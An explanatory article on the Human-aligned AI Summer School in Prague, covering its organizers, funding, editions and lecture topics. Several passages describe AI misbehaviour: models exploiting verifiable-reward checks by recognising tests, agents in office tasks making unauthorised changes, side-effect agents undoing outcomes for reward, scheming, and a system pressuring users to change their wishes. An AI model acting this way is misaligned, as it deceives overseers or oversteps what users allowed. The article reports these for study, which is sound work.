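# The Human-aligned AI Summer School in Prague and Its Organizers

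## What the school is and who organizes it

The Human-aligned AI Summer School (HAAISS) is a four-day course in Prague on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend. It began in 2018, and its organizers announced the sixth edition for July 2026. The teaching is mostly technical. Jan Kulveit and Tomáš Gavenčiak, researchers at Charles University, are most closely associated with the school. Epistea, a Prague nonprofit, supports it.

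Alignment research borrows some of its vocabulary from economics. *Aligned with Whom?* (2022) begins with delegation, where one party (the principal) hands a task to another (the agent). Delegation works only if the agent's goals are close enough to the principal's and the agent has some room to use its own judgment. With AI, someone must also give the agent its goals and choose ones that lead to outcomes the principal wants. The paper's idealized benchmark is a case where the two sets of goals match and everyone knows exactly how goals turn into actions, so no problem would remain between that principal and that agent.

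The school does field-building, which means bringing people into a research field, training them and connecting them, as distinct from doing the research. In its strategy for 2018, the Czech Association for Effective Altruism explained that alignment needed a school because the field was so young that most beginners had to learn the basics "without textbooks or teachers".

The organizers aim the school at researchers who want to learn about alignment, PhD students, people who work in machine learning outside universities, and "talented students". They expect participants to know current machine learning, including deep learning (training neural networks of many layers), reinforcement learning (training a system by reward), and some of the underlying theory. For 2022, according to Privacy Salon's *Human-aligned AI Summer School* listing, they also recommended a general grasp of the alignment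 problem, specification gaming (when a system satisfies its objective as written but misses the purpose), instrumental goals (things such as money or computing power that help with almost any other goal), and interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model).

### Six editions in nine summers

*Human-aligned AI summer school* describes the first edition. An attendee wrote this summary the following week, from memory of about fifteen hours of talks. The second edition is less well documented. Epistea ran a workshop near Prague, the *Epistea Summer Experiment*, from 28 July to 4 August 2019 and assured applicants that they could attend both it and the school, so the school must have been close to those dates without overlapping them. The organizers' later numbering is also consistent with a 2019 edition, since *Announcing Human-aligned AI Summer School* counts 2024 as the fourth.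 The 2022 dates come from *newsletter #25* of prg.ai, an association that promotes AI in Prague, and the 2025 dates come from the organizers' *Apply now to Human-Aligned AI Summer School 2025*.

| Edition | Dates | How the date is known |
|---|---|---|
| First | August 2018 | Attendee's account |
| Second | Summer 2019, exact days uncertain | Indirectly, from Epistea's workshop |
| Third | 4–7 August 2022 | Announced beforehand |
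| Fourth | 17–20 July 2024 | Announced beforehand |
| Fifth | 22–25 July 2025 | Announced beforehand |
| Sixth | 13–16 July 2026 | Announced beforehand |

The school skipped 2020, 2021 and 2023, though people often call it annual. The pandemic is probably the reason for the first two gaps, but the evidence is indirect. The *Predicted AI alignment event calendar* lists a school for July or August 2020 as a guess based on the previous two years, and notes that many of that year's events had moved online. It doesn't mention any decision by the school's organizers. There isn't even indirect evidence of why the school skipped 2023.

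### The people

No edition seems to have a published list of its organizing team. The available records show only who signed an announcement, who spoke, and who received a grant.

Kulveit has the longest visible connection to the school. In his Effective Altruism Forum profile, he lists it among his projects, along with Epistea Lab and a European summer program on rationality. He holds a doctorate in physics from Charles University. MATS, which trains alignment researchers, describes his later career in its profile *Jan Kulveit*. He was a research fellow at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, where he worked on existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or long-term prospects). During the pandemic he co-founded a forecasting project and advised governments and the World Health Organization. He then co-founded the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group (ACS) in Prague. According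 to the Foresight Institute's page *Jan Kulveit*, he also co-founded an IT company, two social businesses and the Czech chapter of Wikimedia. He directed the 2023 and 2024 camps of PAIR, a program on AI and reasoning for teenagers and young adults.

Gavenčiak is a theoretical computer scientist. Before ACS, he worked in the applied mathematics department at Charles University, in an algorithms group at ETH Zurich and at Google's Zurich office, and did independent alignment research for a time. His subjects include game theory, the mathematics of how agents with different aims interact, and he wrote a software library for it. He also used to organize seminars for gifted high-school students. He is the named recipient of a Long-Term Future Fund grant for the 2022 edition, which is about the clearest link in the record between one person and one edition.

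On 20 May 2026, Anna Gajdová and Vojta Kovařík signed the announcement of that year's edition along with Gavenčiak and Kulveit. Kovařík, of the Czech Technical University, was listed as a speaker the year before. Gajdová has been publicizing programs in this circle since at least January 2020. Most of Gajdová's posts on the forum LessWrong are calls for applications to Epistea's workshops, a research fellowship and several summer camps on rationality and AI for young people. All four signatories may have organized the 2026 edition, but their signatures show only that they helped to invite people.

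### The bodies behind the school

The earliest of the school's organizers is the Czech Association for Effective Altruism, which started in 2016. Effective altruism is a movement whose members try to use evidence and calculation to work out how to do the most good with their time and money. The association gained experience running events early. Its 2016 conference drew 122 participants, and through organizing it the association grew from three founders to fifteen members. In 2017 it handled all the logistics for two workshops with the Center for Applied Rationality, a Berkeley organization that teaches better reasoning. The workshops drew 60 people from many countries.

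For 2018 the association planned a "Summer School of AGI Safety" for Czech and foreign participants with a quantitative education. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a system that can do most of the mental tasks people can.) The plan's city, year, subject and audience all fit the school that opened that August, and Gavenčiak was an active member of the association, so it is reasonable to treat the plan as the school's origin. The plan was tentative, and the association warned that it would depend on funding and its members' spare time.

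The same document contains an argument for Prague. Czech salaries were too low for members to do much good by earning and donating, so they looked for what the city could offer cheaply and settled on research and events. A conference there cost far less than one in London or Berlin, the city had good flights to Britain, and much of Germany was within four or five hours by road. The association also wanted to explore founding a research institution for existential risk and AI safety with an academic partner, and four years later Kulveit and Gavenčiak had one.

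Kulveit and a few collaborators founded Epistea in 2019 to research and teach rationality, especially how groups come to hold accurate beliefs. That summer's workshop was its first experiment. They planned a series for 2020, but the pandemic stopped it, and most of the original staff went elsewhere. In 2022 Irena Kotíková was looking for a fiscal sponsor for her projects. A fiscal sponsor is an organization that receives and administers money for projects that have no legal entity. She and Kulveit decided to rebuild Epistea for that purpose, as an umbrella organization under her leadership.

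The relaunched Epistea provides staff, operations, infrastructure and fiscal sponsorship, and also runs a few projects itself, including a coworking house in Prague. It counts the school and ACS among the projects it supports rather than those it runs, so it is better described as providing administrative support to the school than as owning it.

The school's academic home is the Center for Theoretical Study (CTS), a small interdisciplinary institute of Charles University. The CTS *People* page lists Kulveit and Gavenčiak alongside phenomenologists, macroecologists, anthropologists, economists, a mathematical physicist who studies phase transitions and an archaeologist of the Neolithic. The Privacy Salon listing gives CTS as the location of the 2022 edition. That year the organizers also invited applications from people in evolutionary biology, behavioral economics and statistical mechanics,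 a range that is unusual for a machine-learning course but resembles the mix of fields at CTS.

ACS is the alignment group within this institute. Its founders introduced it in 2022 in *Announcing the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group*, which they wrote with Gavin Leech, one of their first collaborators. The founders wanted access to a university's knowledge and to critics who would hold them to academic norms. They also wanted students to be able to work on alignment without harming their academic careers. A nonprofit alongside the university group let them hire flexibly and pay competitive salaries.

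### What ACS works on

The school teaches parts of its founders' research program. The program starts from what they call an alignment interface, the boundary between two systems with different goals, such as an AI developer and its AI system, the developer and its government, or two governments. Kulveit and Gavenčiak think it quite likely that these interfaces interact strongly, whereas researchers usually pick one and assume that problems at the others will be resolved without separate work. For instance, they might assume that the first powerful AI, once aligned with its creators, will deal with politics well. But suppose a company succeeds in aligning a narrow system that is very good at modeling and persuading people. That would solve the problem between the company and its system, but the system would then start to affect elections and diplomacy.

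Their central topic is hierarchical agency. A company behaves in many ways like an agent, with aims and plans, and so do the employees who make it up. Game theory has a rich mathematics for agents on the same level, covering cooperation, threats and betrayal, but the founders saw no equally good mathematics for the relation between a composite agent and its parts. People often describe such relations in ordinary language, as when they say that a movement turns its followers into cultists, or that a team and the company around it compete for an employee's loyalty. Existing theories cover some of this. Social choice theory studies how individual preferences add up to a collective one, but explains little about how the collective reshapes its members. Models of markets and traders cover influence in both directions, but allow only a narrow range of interactions. ACS wants a "vertical game theory".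 One commenter under the announcement pointed out that organizational economists already have a great deal of game theory about firms, managers and employees, but added that their field is itself unsolved. The gap may therefore be real but smaller than the founders made it look.

The next topic applies the same idea to a single person. Most alignment proposals assume that the principal has consistent wishes, but people don't. In the founders' toy model, a person H consists of parts p₁, p₂ and so on, each with different wants, plus a shared picture of the world and a rule Σ, such as voting, that turns the parts' wants into a decision. An alignment method is a function f that takes H and returns an AI system, A = f(H). Different choices of f can align A with H in incompatible ways. For example, a smoker may want a cigarette tonight and also want to have quit by spring. An assistant that follows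 whichever wish is currently stronger buys the cigarettes, while one that serves the longer-term wish hides them. A third might try to make the smoker's wishes consistent because that would make its job easier. The founders worry most about this last case, because under some definitions of alignment, a system that looks successfully aligned would have a reason to pressure people into becoming more consistent.

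The announcement's remaining topic is ecosystems of AI services, an idea that owes much to the researcher Eric Drexler. In such an ecosystem, many systems of differing power and specialization coexist, and none can take over the rest. The dangers include patterns that nobody built, which emerge from the whole and begin to act as if they had goals of their own.

### The objection under the announcement

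The sharpest criticism came from a commenter whom others in the thread call Eliezer, evidently Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest and most pessimistic writers on AI risk. He held that the interface between developers and one AI is "hugely more difficult, hugely more lethal" than every other. He granted that laboratory leaks and poor understanding in governments are real problems, but said the skills for handling them have nothing in common with the skill of building a very intelligent machine that does not kill everyone. He thought that drawing all the interfaces in one diagram wrongly suggests they are similar. He also suspected a selection effect, in which people who grasp how hard the technical problem is have gone quiet, while those who remain eager pick something that looks more solvable.

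Replying from the group's side, one writer attributed the disagreement to different intuitions. He said Yudkowsky imagines sharp thresholds between weak systems that cannot help and strong ones that kill. He argued that if progress is mostly continuous, politics and daily life will become very strange well before the critical moment, and no single system will be stronger than the rest of the world combined, so safety would depend on aligning the whole ecosystem. He conceded that if he shared Yudkowsky's view, he would be much more pessimistic, including about his own work. One commenter shared Yudkowsky's reaction and did not think continuity was the crux. Another objected that "continuity" combined separate claims, since AI might advance slowly without there ever being a model weak enough to be safe and strong enough to help with alignment.

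A better reply to the objection is that the interfaces were meant to show that nobody has a clear account of what alignment should achieve when the party to be served is itself divided, and were never mainly an argument for work on governance. This gives a purely technical researcher a reason to care about the wider picture. The appeal to continuity does not, because one could accept slow progress and strange politics and still think that neither helps anyone build a safe machine. But the reply does not answer Yudkowsky's practical complaint, since in 2022 ACS had a list of questions and some intuitions about why they mattered, but no result yet that a developer could use.

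### From hierarchical agency to gradual disempowerment

In a footnote to the announcement, the founders wrote that composite agents such as states and companies already hold more power than individuals, and that this would probably persist while their substrate "gradually changes from humans to machines". Kulveit and co-authors examined that possibility in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they depend on them as workers, taxpayers, voters and audiences. As AI takes over these functions, the dependence weakens, and so does much of the pressure that keeps institutions answerable. People could therefore lose control over their future without any machine seizing it. They relate their argument to earlier warnings, including Paul Christiano's 2019 description of a "slow-rolling catastrophe" in which machine learning makes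 society better at pursuing whatever it can measure.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes this scenario and a similar one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh for an assumption common to such accounts, that technical progress in AI continues without interruption while humans gradually lose power. Chip factories and data centers need functioning markets and states, so if those erode, progress might stall before people have lost very much.

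In October 2025, the group advertised new positions in *ACS is hiring*. Gradual disempowerment had by then become a research line with its own fellowship, open to both economic modeling and historical analysis. The other positions were for research on the psychology and sociology of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, including how the models understand themselves and how ideologies spread between AIs. The contracts were for one or two years, in Prague, London or the San Francisco Bay Area. The group had moved somewhat from the pure theory of 2022 toward experiments. The topics announced for the school's 2026 edition include both sides of the group's work, the alignment of complex systems and the psychology of language models.

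## What each edition taught and who taught it

Since at least 2022 the organizers have said, in almost the same words each time, that the school focuses more on exploring approaches and frameworks than on presenting the latest results. That should keep a course useful for longer, since the reasoning behind a method still helps after newer systems beat its scores. The topics have still changed a lot, because AI has. In 2018 the lecturers mostly discussed agents that maximize a reward in a small, fully specified world, while most of the topics for 2026 concern language models.

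### 2018: learning what people want

*Human-aligned AI summer school*, an attendee's account, lists four lecturers at the first edition: Daniel Filan, Abram Demski, Daniel Braun and Victoria Krakovna. The attendee apologized for leaving out some talks, so there may have been other lecturers.

Filan taught value learning, the attempt to infer what people value from what they do. The ambitious form aims to learn people's preferences over long-term outcomes, and the narrow form only their subgoals, such as catching a particular train. The main technique is inverse reinforcement learning. It looks for a reward that would explain observed behavior, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning looks for behavior that earns a lot of a given reward.

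Many different rewards can explain the same behavior, so a method needs some way of choosing among them. Filan covered two. The Bayesian method starts with a prior probability for each candidate reward R and updates it on what the person did:

P(R | behavior) ∝ P(behavior | R) · P(R)

To compute the first term on the right, a computer must work out how someone who wanted R would act. That means solving a planning problem for every candidate R, which is too slow in practice. The maximum entropy method describes each possible path τ by features f(τ), such as its length or cost, and gives the path a probability proportional to exp(θ·f(τ)). The algorithm must learn the weights θ. This method works better, partly because its sums are easier to approximate.

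Filan also gave reasons not to do value learning. It is inefficient, the true reward may not be among the candidates, and it can be unclear what counts as an action (in a football game, for instance). It also depends heavily on a model of how rational people are. If that model is wrong about people's mistakes, the system will treat some of those mistakes as preferences.

Another problem is that people may behave differently when they know a machine is learning from them, for example by slowing down to make a movement clear. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning treats this as a game in which the human and the AI both receive the human's reward, so the human has a reason to teach. In the related off-switch game, an AI that is unsure what the human wants can gain by leaving the switch enabled, because a human reaching for it is evidence that the planned action is bad. Inverse reward design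 applies similar caution to hand-written rewards. The AI estimates which situations the designer probably didn't think through and, if it is risk-averse, avoids them.

### 2018: limited minds and embedded agents

Braun and Filan both lectured on bounded rationality, the study of how agents decide with limited information and computing power. Braun treated deliberation as something with a price. Moving from a broad set of options B to a narrower choice A costs an amount proportional to the Shannon information of A given B, so picking one option out of eight equally likely ones costs three bits. In the standard form of this theory, an agent starts with default habits p₀ and chooses a new distribution p over actions to maximize

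E[U] − c · KL(p‖p₀)

Here E[U] is the expected utility, KL measures how far p has moved from the defaults, and c is the utility the agent gives up for each unit of information it processes. When c is small, the agent comes close to the ideal maximizer of economics textbooks, but as c grows it mostly sticks to its defaults.

Filan's talk covered a more specific departure from the ideal: people tend to plan in chunks, deciding first to go to the station and only later which street to take. This is missing from a common model in value learning, the Boltzmann-rational person, who picks each action with a probability proportional to the exponential of its value, and so makes small mistakes often and large ones rarely. Hierarchical reinforcement learning represents the chunks as "options", sequences of actions that a planner can treat as single moves while the usual equations for computing values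 still hold.

Demski's first talk, on the post "Probability is Real, and Value is Complex", confused several people, including the attendee. It compared two foundations for decision theory. Leonard Savage's axioms keep beliefs about the world separate from the value of outcomes, while the Jeffrey–Bolker axioms give every proposition both a probability and a value. If each proposition is drawn as an arrow, with its probability on the horizontal axis and its probability times its value on the vertical axis, better propositions have steeper arrows. Rotating all the arrows together, within limits, changes the probabilities but not the ranking, so an agent's preferences alone don't determine its beliefs. The attendee thought, with some uncertainty, that this challenged agent designs that rely on Bayesian updating.

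The second talk was about embedded agents, which are part of the world they reason about. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, contrasted them with the agents of traditional models, which stand cleanly apart from their environment. One of the problems Demski raised in Prague was naturalized induction, which MIRI's *Embedded World-Models* defines as the problem that an agent must include a model of itself in its model of the world. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit.)

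### 2018: the vase on the conveyor belt

Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, lectured on side effects. Krakovna (2018), in *AI Safety*, defined these as disruptions to the environment that are unnecessary for achieving the agent's objective. If a robot breaks a vase while carrying boxes, that is a side effect because it could have gone around the vase, but breaking eggs to make an omelette is not. The aim was a general penalty that would discourage side effects without requiring a list of every object worth protecting.

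In the scheme of Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, the agent receives its task reward r minus a penalty:

r − β·d(s; s′)

The current state is s, and s′ is a baseline state. The function d measures the difference between them, and β sets how much that difference matters. The agent's starting state is an obvious baseline, but it works badly when other things in the world are changing too. In one test, a conveyor belt carried a dish of sushi toward a hungry person. Some agents took the dish off the belt, because the starting state would have been unreachable once the person ate the sushi.

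The inaction baseline, which is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing, removes that incentive but creates another. Suppose the belt is carrying a vase that will break at the end, and the agent earns 50 points for lifting it off. The episode lasts 20 steps. Had the agent done nothing, the vase would have broken, so an intact vase counts as a deviation. If that deviation costs one point per step, an agent that saves the vase at the start and leaves it safe pays about 20 points and finishes with 30. If it instead puts the vase back on the belt, and the vase breaks four steps later, it pays only about 4 and finishes with 46. The best plan is to rescue the vase, collect the reward and then let the vase break. (The cost per step and the four-step delay are only for illustration.)

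Krakovna's answer was relative reachability, which penalizes an agent for losing options it would otherwise have had:

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) · Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

The sum runs over all states x in the set S. In the simplest version, R(s; x) is 1 if the agent can get from s to x and 0 if it can't. In the baseline the vase is broken, and no state with an intact vase is reachable. After the rescue, the agent can reach the intact states, and it can also reach the broken ones by putting the vase back. It has lost no options, so the penalty is zero and breaking the vase wouldn't lower it.

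The revised paper shows that this works only for some versions of the measure. If R also depends on how many steps away a state is, the rescue makes the broken-vase states slightly harder to reach than they would be by default. This brings back a small penalty, and in the experiments the agent again put the vase back on the belt. Even the simple version only removes the agent's reason to break the vase. It doesn't penalize breaking it, since the vase breaks in the baseline anyway.

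Krakovna and colleagues therefore changed the baseline as well. Their stepwise version compares the current state with the one that would have resulted if the agent had skipped only its latest action. The agent is penalized once for lifting the vase, when it earns the reward, and can't cancel that penalty later. Because a vase on the belt takes a few steps to break, the method also simulates what would follow from each state if the agent stayed idle, and compares the results. Putting the vase back then counts as new damage. With this baseline, relative reachability also passed the sushi test and a third test in which the agent had to avoid pushing a box into a corner.

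These were tiny grid worlds, and the exact calculation compares every pair of states, which is impossible in any realistic setting. "Doing nothing" can also be a poor baseline. If an agent is driving on a winding road, doing nothing for a moment leads to a crash, so an agent judged against that baseline gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car. After the school, Filan interviewed Krakovna on the podcast AXRP (2021) about relative reachability and a later measure based on whether the agent could still carry out future tasks.

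### 2019 and 2022: little trace of the teaching

No program or speaker list is readily available for 2019. The 2022 speakers are also unknown, but the organizers' invitation gives some idea of that year's direction. Privacy Salon's listing, *Human-aligned AI summer school*, has no year, but it is almost certainly from 2022 because its wording closely matches the June 2022 notice in *prg.ai newsletter #25*, including the invitation to people from three fields outside machine learning.

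The three fields suit the research program that Kulveit and Gavenčiak were then starting. Evolutionary biologists study how cells or insects come to act as one organism or colony. Researchers in statistical mechanics derive the behavior of a whole from that of its many parts. Behavioral economists document how people fall short of the rational ideal, already a topic in 2018. It is unclear whether anyone from these fields taught or only attended.

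### 2024: language models arrive

The organizers announced six topics for the fourth edition: an overview of the alignment problem, alignment of large language models, evaluation of AI systems by their behavior, interpretability and the science of deep learning, alignment theory, and alignment in complex systems with many agents. They presented theory as a complement to "prosaic" work on current systems and hoped that deeper understanding would generalize better.

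The language-model topic centered on RLHF and DPO. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers from a model. Developers then fit a second model, the reward model, so that the probability of someone preferring answer A to answer B is σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ is a curve that turns any number into a probability. Finally they adjust the language model to maximize

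E[r] − c · KL(π‖π₀)

where π is the adjusted model and π₀ the original. The second term keeps the model from drifting into strange text that happens to fool the reward model.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without the separate reward model. The best solution to the formula above implies a reward for every answer, which depends on how much more likely the adjusted model is to give that answer than the original was. Developers can therefore train on the comparisons directly, minimizing

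−log σ( c·log[π(A)/π₀(A)] − c·log[π(B)/π₀(B)] )

for each pair in which people preferred A to B. In effect, training makes A more likely relative to B, measured against where the original model started.

Someone who had attended in 2018 would have recognized much of this. The RLHF objective has the same form as Braun's trade-off between gaining utility and staying close to one's defaults. The formula for people's choices is the Boltzmann-rational model applied to two options, so it has the weakness Filan had described. If raters reliably prefer flattering or confident answers, the method treats such answers as what they want.

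It is harder to establish who taught in 2024. The organizers said they would announce more speakers, but a final list isn't readily available. Bereska, a co-founder of the AI Safety Initiative Amsterdam, lists attending that year's school, so it did take place.

### 2025: three areas and ten speakers

The organizers grouped the fifth edition's topics into three areas. The first, technical alignment research, covered behavioral evaluations and mechanistic interpretability, which explains a neural network's behavior by its internal computations. It also covered scalable oversight, the problem of supervising systems whose work is too long or difficult for people to check unaided, and model organisms of misalignment, which are models that researchers train to have a flaw, such as deceptiveness, so they can study it.

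The second area, strategy, covered timelines, governance, economic models of AI development and the risk of gradual disempowerment. The third, foundational frameworks, returned to bounded rationality and theories of agency, and added cooperation among many agents and more realistic accounts of how agents pursue goals.

This is the only edition with a complete list of confirmed speakers:

| Speaker | Affiliation in the announcement |
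|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger (remote) | Anthropic |
| Noah Siegel | Google DeepMind |
| Standa Fort | A startup in stealth; formerly Anthropic and DeepMind |
| Fazl Barez | University of Oxford |
| Lewis Hammond | Cooperative AI Foundation; University of Oxford |
| Nathaniel Sauerberg | University of Texas at Austin |
| Torben Swoboda | KU Leuven; Vlerick Business School |
| Gavin Leech | University of Cambridge; Arb Research |
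| Jan Kulveit | ACS, Charles University |
| Vojta Kovařík | Czech Technical University |

The list doesn't match speakers to lectures. The organizers brought in speakers from two leading AI companies and from universities, as well as people from their own circle, such as Kulveit himself and Leech, an early collaborator of ACS.

### 2026: old arguments and new training methods

The 2026 announcement listed five themes. The first was a review of how the classical arguments for AI risk had held up against a decade of evidence. The arguments include those about sudden jumps in capability, mesa-optimization (when training produces a system that itself pursues goals, possibly not the ones its developers intended) and scheming (when a model hides its aims and pretends to be aligned).

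Another theme was what developers do to a language model after its initial training on large amounts of text. Mid-training continues that training on a smaller, more carefully chosen dataset. In character training, developers try to give a model stable traits, such as honesty or curiosity, that hold across conversations. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the learned reward model with an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct or a program passes its tests. The model can't earn reward by flattering a human rater, but it can still exploit a gap in the check, perhaps by writing code that recognizes the tests and returns the expected output.

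The organizers also planned sessions on understanding AIs at several levels, from mechanistic interpretability, which studies the parts of a network, to the psychology of language models, which looks for stable patterns in how a whole model behaves and describes itself.

Representational alignment is "alignment" in a different sense, meaning similarity between the internal representations of different systems. The natural abstraction hypothesis is that many kinds of minds would independently arrive at some of the same convenient summaries of the world, such as "tree" or "temperature". The Platonic representation hypothesis is that the representations of capable networks become more alike as the networks improve, even when one learns from images and another from text. If an AI's concept of a person is close to ours, it should be easier to specify goals about people, though a system can share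 our concepts without caring about the things they describe.

The fifth theme was the alignment of complex systems, including how to align a whole civilization after AGI arrives. The organizers were still confirming speakers when they published the announcement in May, and neither a final list nor an attendee's account is readily available.

### What changed and what lasted

Inverse reinforcement learning and side effects are absent from the topics for 2024 through 2026. Value learning continued in the form of RLHF, which also infers a reward from human choices. Side-effect measures such as relative reachability had less lasting influence at the school, probably because they need a defined set of states and a clear idea of what doing nothing means, which are both missing when a language model works in someone's inbox.

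Side effects are still a problem, and a lecture on them would fit a current edition. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 language models on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. In 15.2% of 2,211 runs, a model made a change the user hadn't authorized, such as canceling a whole series of meetings instead of one. Among runs that achieved the user's goal, the figure was still 12.8%. Models did worst on ambiguous requests, acting without asking for clarification 38.8% of the time despite an instruction to ask. Newer models have since replaced some of those tested, so the rates are less informative than the method. The researchers listed the permitted changes for each task in advance, which Krakovna had hoped to avoid.

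Evaluations, interpretability and post-training joined the program along with language models, but the gap in the record between 2018 and 2024 makes it unclear when. Interpretability was already part of the recommended background in 2022. Bounded rationality and theories of agency were on the program in both 2018 and 2025, though not by name in the topics for 2024 or 2026. Coverage of multi-agent questions grew most clearly. In 2018 the attendee described games between one human and one AI, while the later programs cover societies of people, institutions and AIs.

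The organizers' own research is also most visible in that growth. Complex systems and multi-agent settings made up one of six topics in 2024 and one of five in 2026, and gradual disempowerment appeared in 2025, soon after Kulveit and co-authors published on it. Gavenčiak has posted about InterLab, a toolkit for experiments with interacting agents, and about how language models' beliefs change while they reason, a subject close to the 2026 material on model psychology. Still, any broad alignment course might include most of the announced topics. Hierarchical agency, the group's most distinctive idea, doesn't appear by name in any of the three latest announcements.

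## How an edition is run, paid for and judged

### From application to recordings

The organizers usually invite applications about two months ahead. According to Kulveit's forum profile, the 2024 call came out on 22 May, eight weeks before the school opened. The 2026 call came out at almost the same time of year. In 2022 applicants had a fixed deadline. *Open Thread 226*, a weekly notice on the blog Astral Codex Ten, asked readers to apply before 19 June. It described a three-day program, although the announced dates covered four days. Since 2024 the organizers have reviewed applications as they arrive. Early applicants can therefore plan their travel, but the organizers have to judge each person without knowing who will apply later.

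The calls describe who should apply but not how the organizers choose among applicants, and no figure is readily available for how many they turn away. In late June 2025, about four weeks before the start, Gavenčiak posted that the school still had room and some money to support participants. He asked for help reaching technical students and researchers who might be new to alignment but had strong backgrounds in machine learning, mathematics or computer science. The organizers had already accepted what they called "a very strong cohort", so a high standard may explain some of the free places. They probably also had trouble reaching people who didn't already follow the field, since they asked for newcomers in particular. The next year, in *Apply now to Human-Aligned AI Summer School 2026*, the organizers urged people to apply early because they expected most places to fill by mid-June.

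The four days combine lectures, including series on a single topic, with smaller workshops and discussions, expert panels, and free time to meet people and think up projects. Applicants commit before seeing a timetable. *Apply now to Human-Aligned AI Summer School 2025* promised a detailed program shortly before the event and gave the previous year's as an example.

The best evidence of how this works in practice is from 2018. The attendee's fifteen hours of talks over four days average just under four hours a day, which leaves much of each day for other activities. The Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley (CHAI, 2018) reported that its researcher Daniel Filan spoke to about 30 students at the school, which ran from 2 to 5 August, and also sat on a panel. Total attendance may have been higher, since that figure covers only Filan's audience.

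The organizers also keep a free public archive of lecture recordings from previous years, so the main reason to travel to Prague is for what recordings can't provide, such as workshops, the chance to question speakers and informal conversations.

### Lectures or research time

*What is a Research Summer School?* explains that researchers use "summer school" to mean a short course for research students, rather than holiday classes for children. The Prague school follows this model closely. In 2018 a commenter on the attendee's write-up contrasted it with AI Safety Camp, a research program that was coming to Prague that October. The commenter was probably one of the organizers, since they wrote about what "we may try" in future.

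The comment describes the school as an "academic summer school", with talks by senior researchers, a structured program, social events and university backing, but little time for independent research. The camp complemented it by offering a lot of research time and almost none of those other features. Many of the same people organized and attended both, and Kulveit joined one of the camp's teams.

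The camp's participants first spent seven weeks in online study groups of three to five people, then met for ten days to produce a paper, a long blog post or a code repository. The program later kept this focus on projects. *Thoughts on AI Safety Camp*, which draws on interviews with participants and mentors, describes teams that spend about a hundred hours on a project and present it at the end.

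Participants can hear several competing approaches in a few days, often from the people who developed them, which helps those who haven't yet chosen a problem. The school is also short enough that a doctoral student or an engineer can attend without asking for leave from a project. But four days of lectures aren't enough to tell whether someone would be good at alignment research or enjoy it, and participants leave without any work to show a future supervisor.

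The camp's strength, by contrast, is that a team learns what research is like by doing it and has to resolve its confusions before it can go on. The risk is that beginners spend their hundred hours on a question that an experienced researcher would have quickly talked them out of.

The commenter thought the organizers might one day try a mixture. Later editions have workshops and project brainstorming, but none of the announcements mentions long periods for research.

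University backing also matters for funding. A reader commenting on the camp's announcement asked why the camp needed donations from effective altruists when public research funds existed. A supporter answered that the camp had little credibility with academic funders because it didn't belong to an academic institution, and that explaining alignment to them would take too much time. The school did have university backing, at least in name, but its grants on record still came from effective altruist donors.

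### What the grants cover

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), a grantmaker within EA Funds that supports work on the long-term future, paid toward three editions:

| Edition | Grant | Planned participants | Grant per planned place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $110,000 | 150 | $733 |
| 2024 | $160,000 | 130 | $1,231 |
| 2025 | $115,000 | 120 | $958 |

These grants total $385,000 for 400 planned places, or about $960 per place. The amount per place rose by about two thirds between 2022 and 2024, then fell by a fifth. It may have peaked in 2024 because the organizers budgeted before they settled on a city. That year's grant was for a school in "Prague/Vienna", but by May *Announcing Human-aligned AI Summer School* named only Prague.

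The full cost of educating one person may be higher than these numbers, because Epistea provides staff and operations, the university may provide rooms, and other donors may have contributed. Participants probably pay for something too. None of the calls from 2024 to 2026 gives a price, but the offer of financial support in 2025 implies that attending costs money, if only for travel.

The number of people is also uncertain. The grants state planned attendance, and in 2025 the organizers were still looking for participants in late June. If 100 people had come that year instead of 120, the same grant would have come to $1,150 per person.

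The fund's report names Gavenčiak as the recipient of the 2022 money, while another listing names the Czech Association for Effective Altruism. Both may be right if one applied and the other held the account. No readily available record shows who paid for the 2018, 2019 or 2026 editions.

The fund kept supporting the school when money became tighter. Applications to the fund grew from 35 a month in late 2021 to 90 a month in early 2023, according to *April 2023*, its report on grants since January 2022 (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). The fund raised its standard at the end of 2022, and the new standard would have ruled out 28% of the grants it had made earlier that year. The school's 2022 grant was probably made before this change, but the next two came after it.

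The school is cheap compared with another event the fund supported. In the same report, Bergal and colleagues describe a grant of $72,827 to the AI safety company Conjecture for a two-day workshop in Japan, planned for about 40 people, half of them alignment researchers from Britain and the United States. That comes to roughly $1,800 per person for half as many days as the school, though long flights and more senior guests would explain much of the difference.

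### Other programs

The school is among the shortest of the programs that share its circle of people, and it asks the least of those who come:

| Program | Length | Intended for | Main activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The school | 4 days | People who know machine learning and want to learn about alignment | Lectures and workshops |
| PIBBSS fellowship, 2022 | 12 weeks | Researchers from other disciplines | A research project with a mentor |
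| Cooperative AI Summer School, 2026 | 5 days | Early-career people already in that field | Talks and group projects |
| Epistea Residency, as planned for 2023 | 10 weeks | Teams working on rationality | A team project |

The PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems) fellowship looked for physicists, biologists, philosophers, neuroscientists and economists whose knowledge of natural intelligence might help with alignment. The school issued a similar interdisciplinary invitation the same year. The fellowship's first round had 20 fellows and 14 mentors, with retreats outside Oxford and near Prague. The stipends alone, at $3,000 a month, cost about $9,000 per fellow, twelve times the school's grant per planned place that summer.

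The fellowship's organizers list a talk at the school, almost certainly in 2022, on how alignment researchers try to gain knowledge. This listing is one of the few records of that year's lectures.

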